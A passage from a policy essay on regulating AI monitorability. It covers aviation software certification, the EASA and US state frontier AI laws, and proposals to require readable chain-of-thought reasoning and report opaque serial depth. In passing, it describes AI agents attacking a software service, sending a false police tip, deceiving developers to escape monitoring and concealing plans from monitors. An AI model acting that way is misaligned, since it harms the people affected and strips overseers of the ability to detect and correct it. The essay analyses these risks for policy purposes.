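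California can also withdraw permission. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian who had been hit by another car. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it said the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business about a year later. A poor account of what the car had done was very expensive for the company, though opaque driving software wasn't a reason for the suspension.

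### Why aircraft software has to be traceable

Testing alone can't establish the level of safety that aviation demands. Regulators expect a failure that would probably destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would take about 114,000 years to fly that many hours, so regulators also examine how the developer built the software.

The accepted method is a standard called DO-178C. Developers break each requirement for the aircraft system into more detailed requirements for the software, then write code to meet them. They have to trace every requirement to the code that carries it out, and every piece of code back to a requirement. If tests based on the requirements never run some part of the code, developers have to add a missing requirement, improve the tests, remove the code or justify keeping it.

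For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose a program deploys the spoilers after landing if the wheels are on the ground and either the throttles are idle or the pilot has selected reverse thrust. Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough:

| Wheels on ground | Throttles idle | Reverse selected | Deploy |
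|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Comparing the first two rows shows the effect of the wheels, the first and third the effect of the throttles, and the last two the effect of reverse thrust.

This method reveals almost nothing about a neural network. The code that runs one consists largely of loops that multiply and add, so a single test may execute nearly every line. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and no individual weight has a separate purpose. Here the law strongly favours hand-written software, and anyone who wants to sell a learned component for an airliner needs another way to satisfy the regulator.

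The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing an approach it calls learning assurance. A developer specifies the conditions in which a machine-learning component will work, such as the kinds of runway and weather, and derives requirements for the training data from them. The developer must then show that the data cover those conditions, that training was controlled and repeatable, and that the finished model performs well on data it hasn't seen. EASA published detailed guidance in 2024 and proposed formal specifications in November 2025, starting with systems that assist people or work alongside them.

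EASA's method keeps traceability for the data and the development work but drops it for individual weights. It still suits systems with separate parts. A developer can write a testable requirement for a network that finds the runway in a camera image, and surround it with ordinary traceable software that rejects impossible answers, but would struggle to specify a single network that flies the whole landing approach. The 2026 EU regulation also requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes new aviation rules for AI safety components.

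Aviation is therefore the clearest exception to the fourth premise, because a manufacturer can't sell an opaque system that the regulator won't certify, even if it's cheaper. But certification is slow and costly, and aviation is a tiny part of the AI market. Lawmakers are unlikely to require similar certification for office assistants or coding agents, whose makers may release several new models a year.

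### What frontier AI laws ask for

The laws aimed at the most capable models require much less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report an incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds a requirement for annual independent audits from 2028, the first in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

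None of the three requires a model's reasoning to be readable. California comes closest. Developers there must address, in their frameworks, the risk that a model will get around their oversight, and must report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. But a developer can only report deception it notices, so if its models' reasoning becomes less readable, it may have fewer incidents to report without being any safer. An audit won't correct this if it only checks that the developer followed its own framework and the framework doesn't mention readable reasoning.

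The laws are also weak on what happens after an incident. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report safety incidents, but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. California is stricter with driverless cars, which must record sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The manufacturer must keep that data for three years. For an AI agent, the equivalent data would be its reasoning text, tool calls and messages to other agents.

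The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models mentions chain-of-thought transparency only as an example of an emerging safety measure. No current frontier AI law gives developers a direct reason to accept the monitorability tax.

### The case for a duty of monitorability

Incidents in 2026 brought calls for stronger rules. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability. They cite OpenAI agents that attacked the software service RubyGems, and Anthropic agents that sent a false tip to a real police department. Investigators need to know whether an agent misunderstood its instructions, ignored them or hid what it was doing. These possibilities call for different remedies and may make different people responsible, but the agent's actions can look the same in all three cases.

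Delaney, Guest and Araujo make a more general case for government action in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They expect monitoring of reasoning text to matter more for public safety and national security as companies use AI in higher-stakes settings. One of them summarizes that work in *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* and calls new designs that reason without text the most worrying threat to this monitoring, because a model's internal numbers are still very hard to interpret.

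A law could respond by requiring measurements. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) is a request to companies, but legislators could turn most of it into legal requirements. Companies would report each model's opaque serial depth, which measures the longest chain of computation the model can carry out without passing through readable text. In the earlier example of recurrent depth, ten loops would give a depth of 640 layers instead of 100. To protect its design, a company could report its model's depth only as a multiple of a public model's depth. Outside evaluators could verify the figure without seeing the design by interviewing staff, backed by a channel for whistleblowers.

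Redwood also wants companies to share their evidence on monitorability regularly, perhaps every six months, and let outside experts run their own tests. Each company would publish a policy on how it trades performance against monitorability. The proposal covers internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, because a company can abandon a design more easily before it has built products around it. These rules would have given outsiders firmer evidence during the argument over Astra.

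Companies already do some of this. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much misbehaviour monitors detect, and how much the reasoning helps monitors detect it. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that no company disclosed all four.

### Costs, evasion and foreign competition

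Redwood concedes that its reporting would reveal some intellectual property. Companies would also pay for the tests and outside reviewers, but these costs don't rise with every answer they sell, so a developer with billions in revenue could absorb them. A duty to keep reasoning readable would burden companies more because it would add the monitorability tax, though their domestic rivals would face it too. Customers would face higher prices or weaker models, and legislators would have to decide how much of that to accept. Korbak, who worries about losing readable reasoning, still warns that most policies to protect it involve complex trade-offs.

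Companies could also comply with the letter of the law without giving their real reasons. The CFPB issued its 2023 circular because a lender might tick the nearest reason on a sample form even if it wasn't the real one. A law that only required models to write out their reasoning would have the same problem, since a developer could train a model to produce tidy text unconnected to its decisions. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, advises developers to avoid training reasoning to "look nice" where possible. Regulators could also encourage evasion by accident, because if prosecutors and plaintiffs use reasoning text as evidence against developers, lawyers will prefer models that write less of it.

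Legislators could instead set a standard for results, such as requiring monitors to catch a certain share of planted misbehaviour, whether by reading text or by a better method invented later. If a monitor catches all of 59 independently chosen cases, an evaluator can be 95% confident that it would catch at least 95% of similar cases, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Showing a catch rate of at least 99% with the same confidence would take 299 cases without a miss. These results may not carry over to real misbehaviour, because a developer that knows the test cases can train its monitor to recognise them, and a model may conceal a real plan better than a planted one. Outside evaluators would therefore need to write fresh cases and keep them secret.

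Competition between countries is harder to deal with. A country can apply its standard to every model sold there, just as American credit law covers foreign lenders that turn down American applicants. But it can't control models that foreign companies use only at home, and it would struggle to control weights that anyone can download. If latent reasoning gives those models a large advantage, governments will be under pressure to relax their own rules. A reporting duty would face less of this pressure, because a developer that publishes its models' depth gives up some secrecy but no performance. However, the developer could still build the less readable model.
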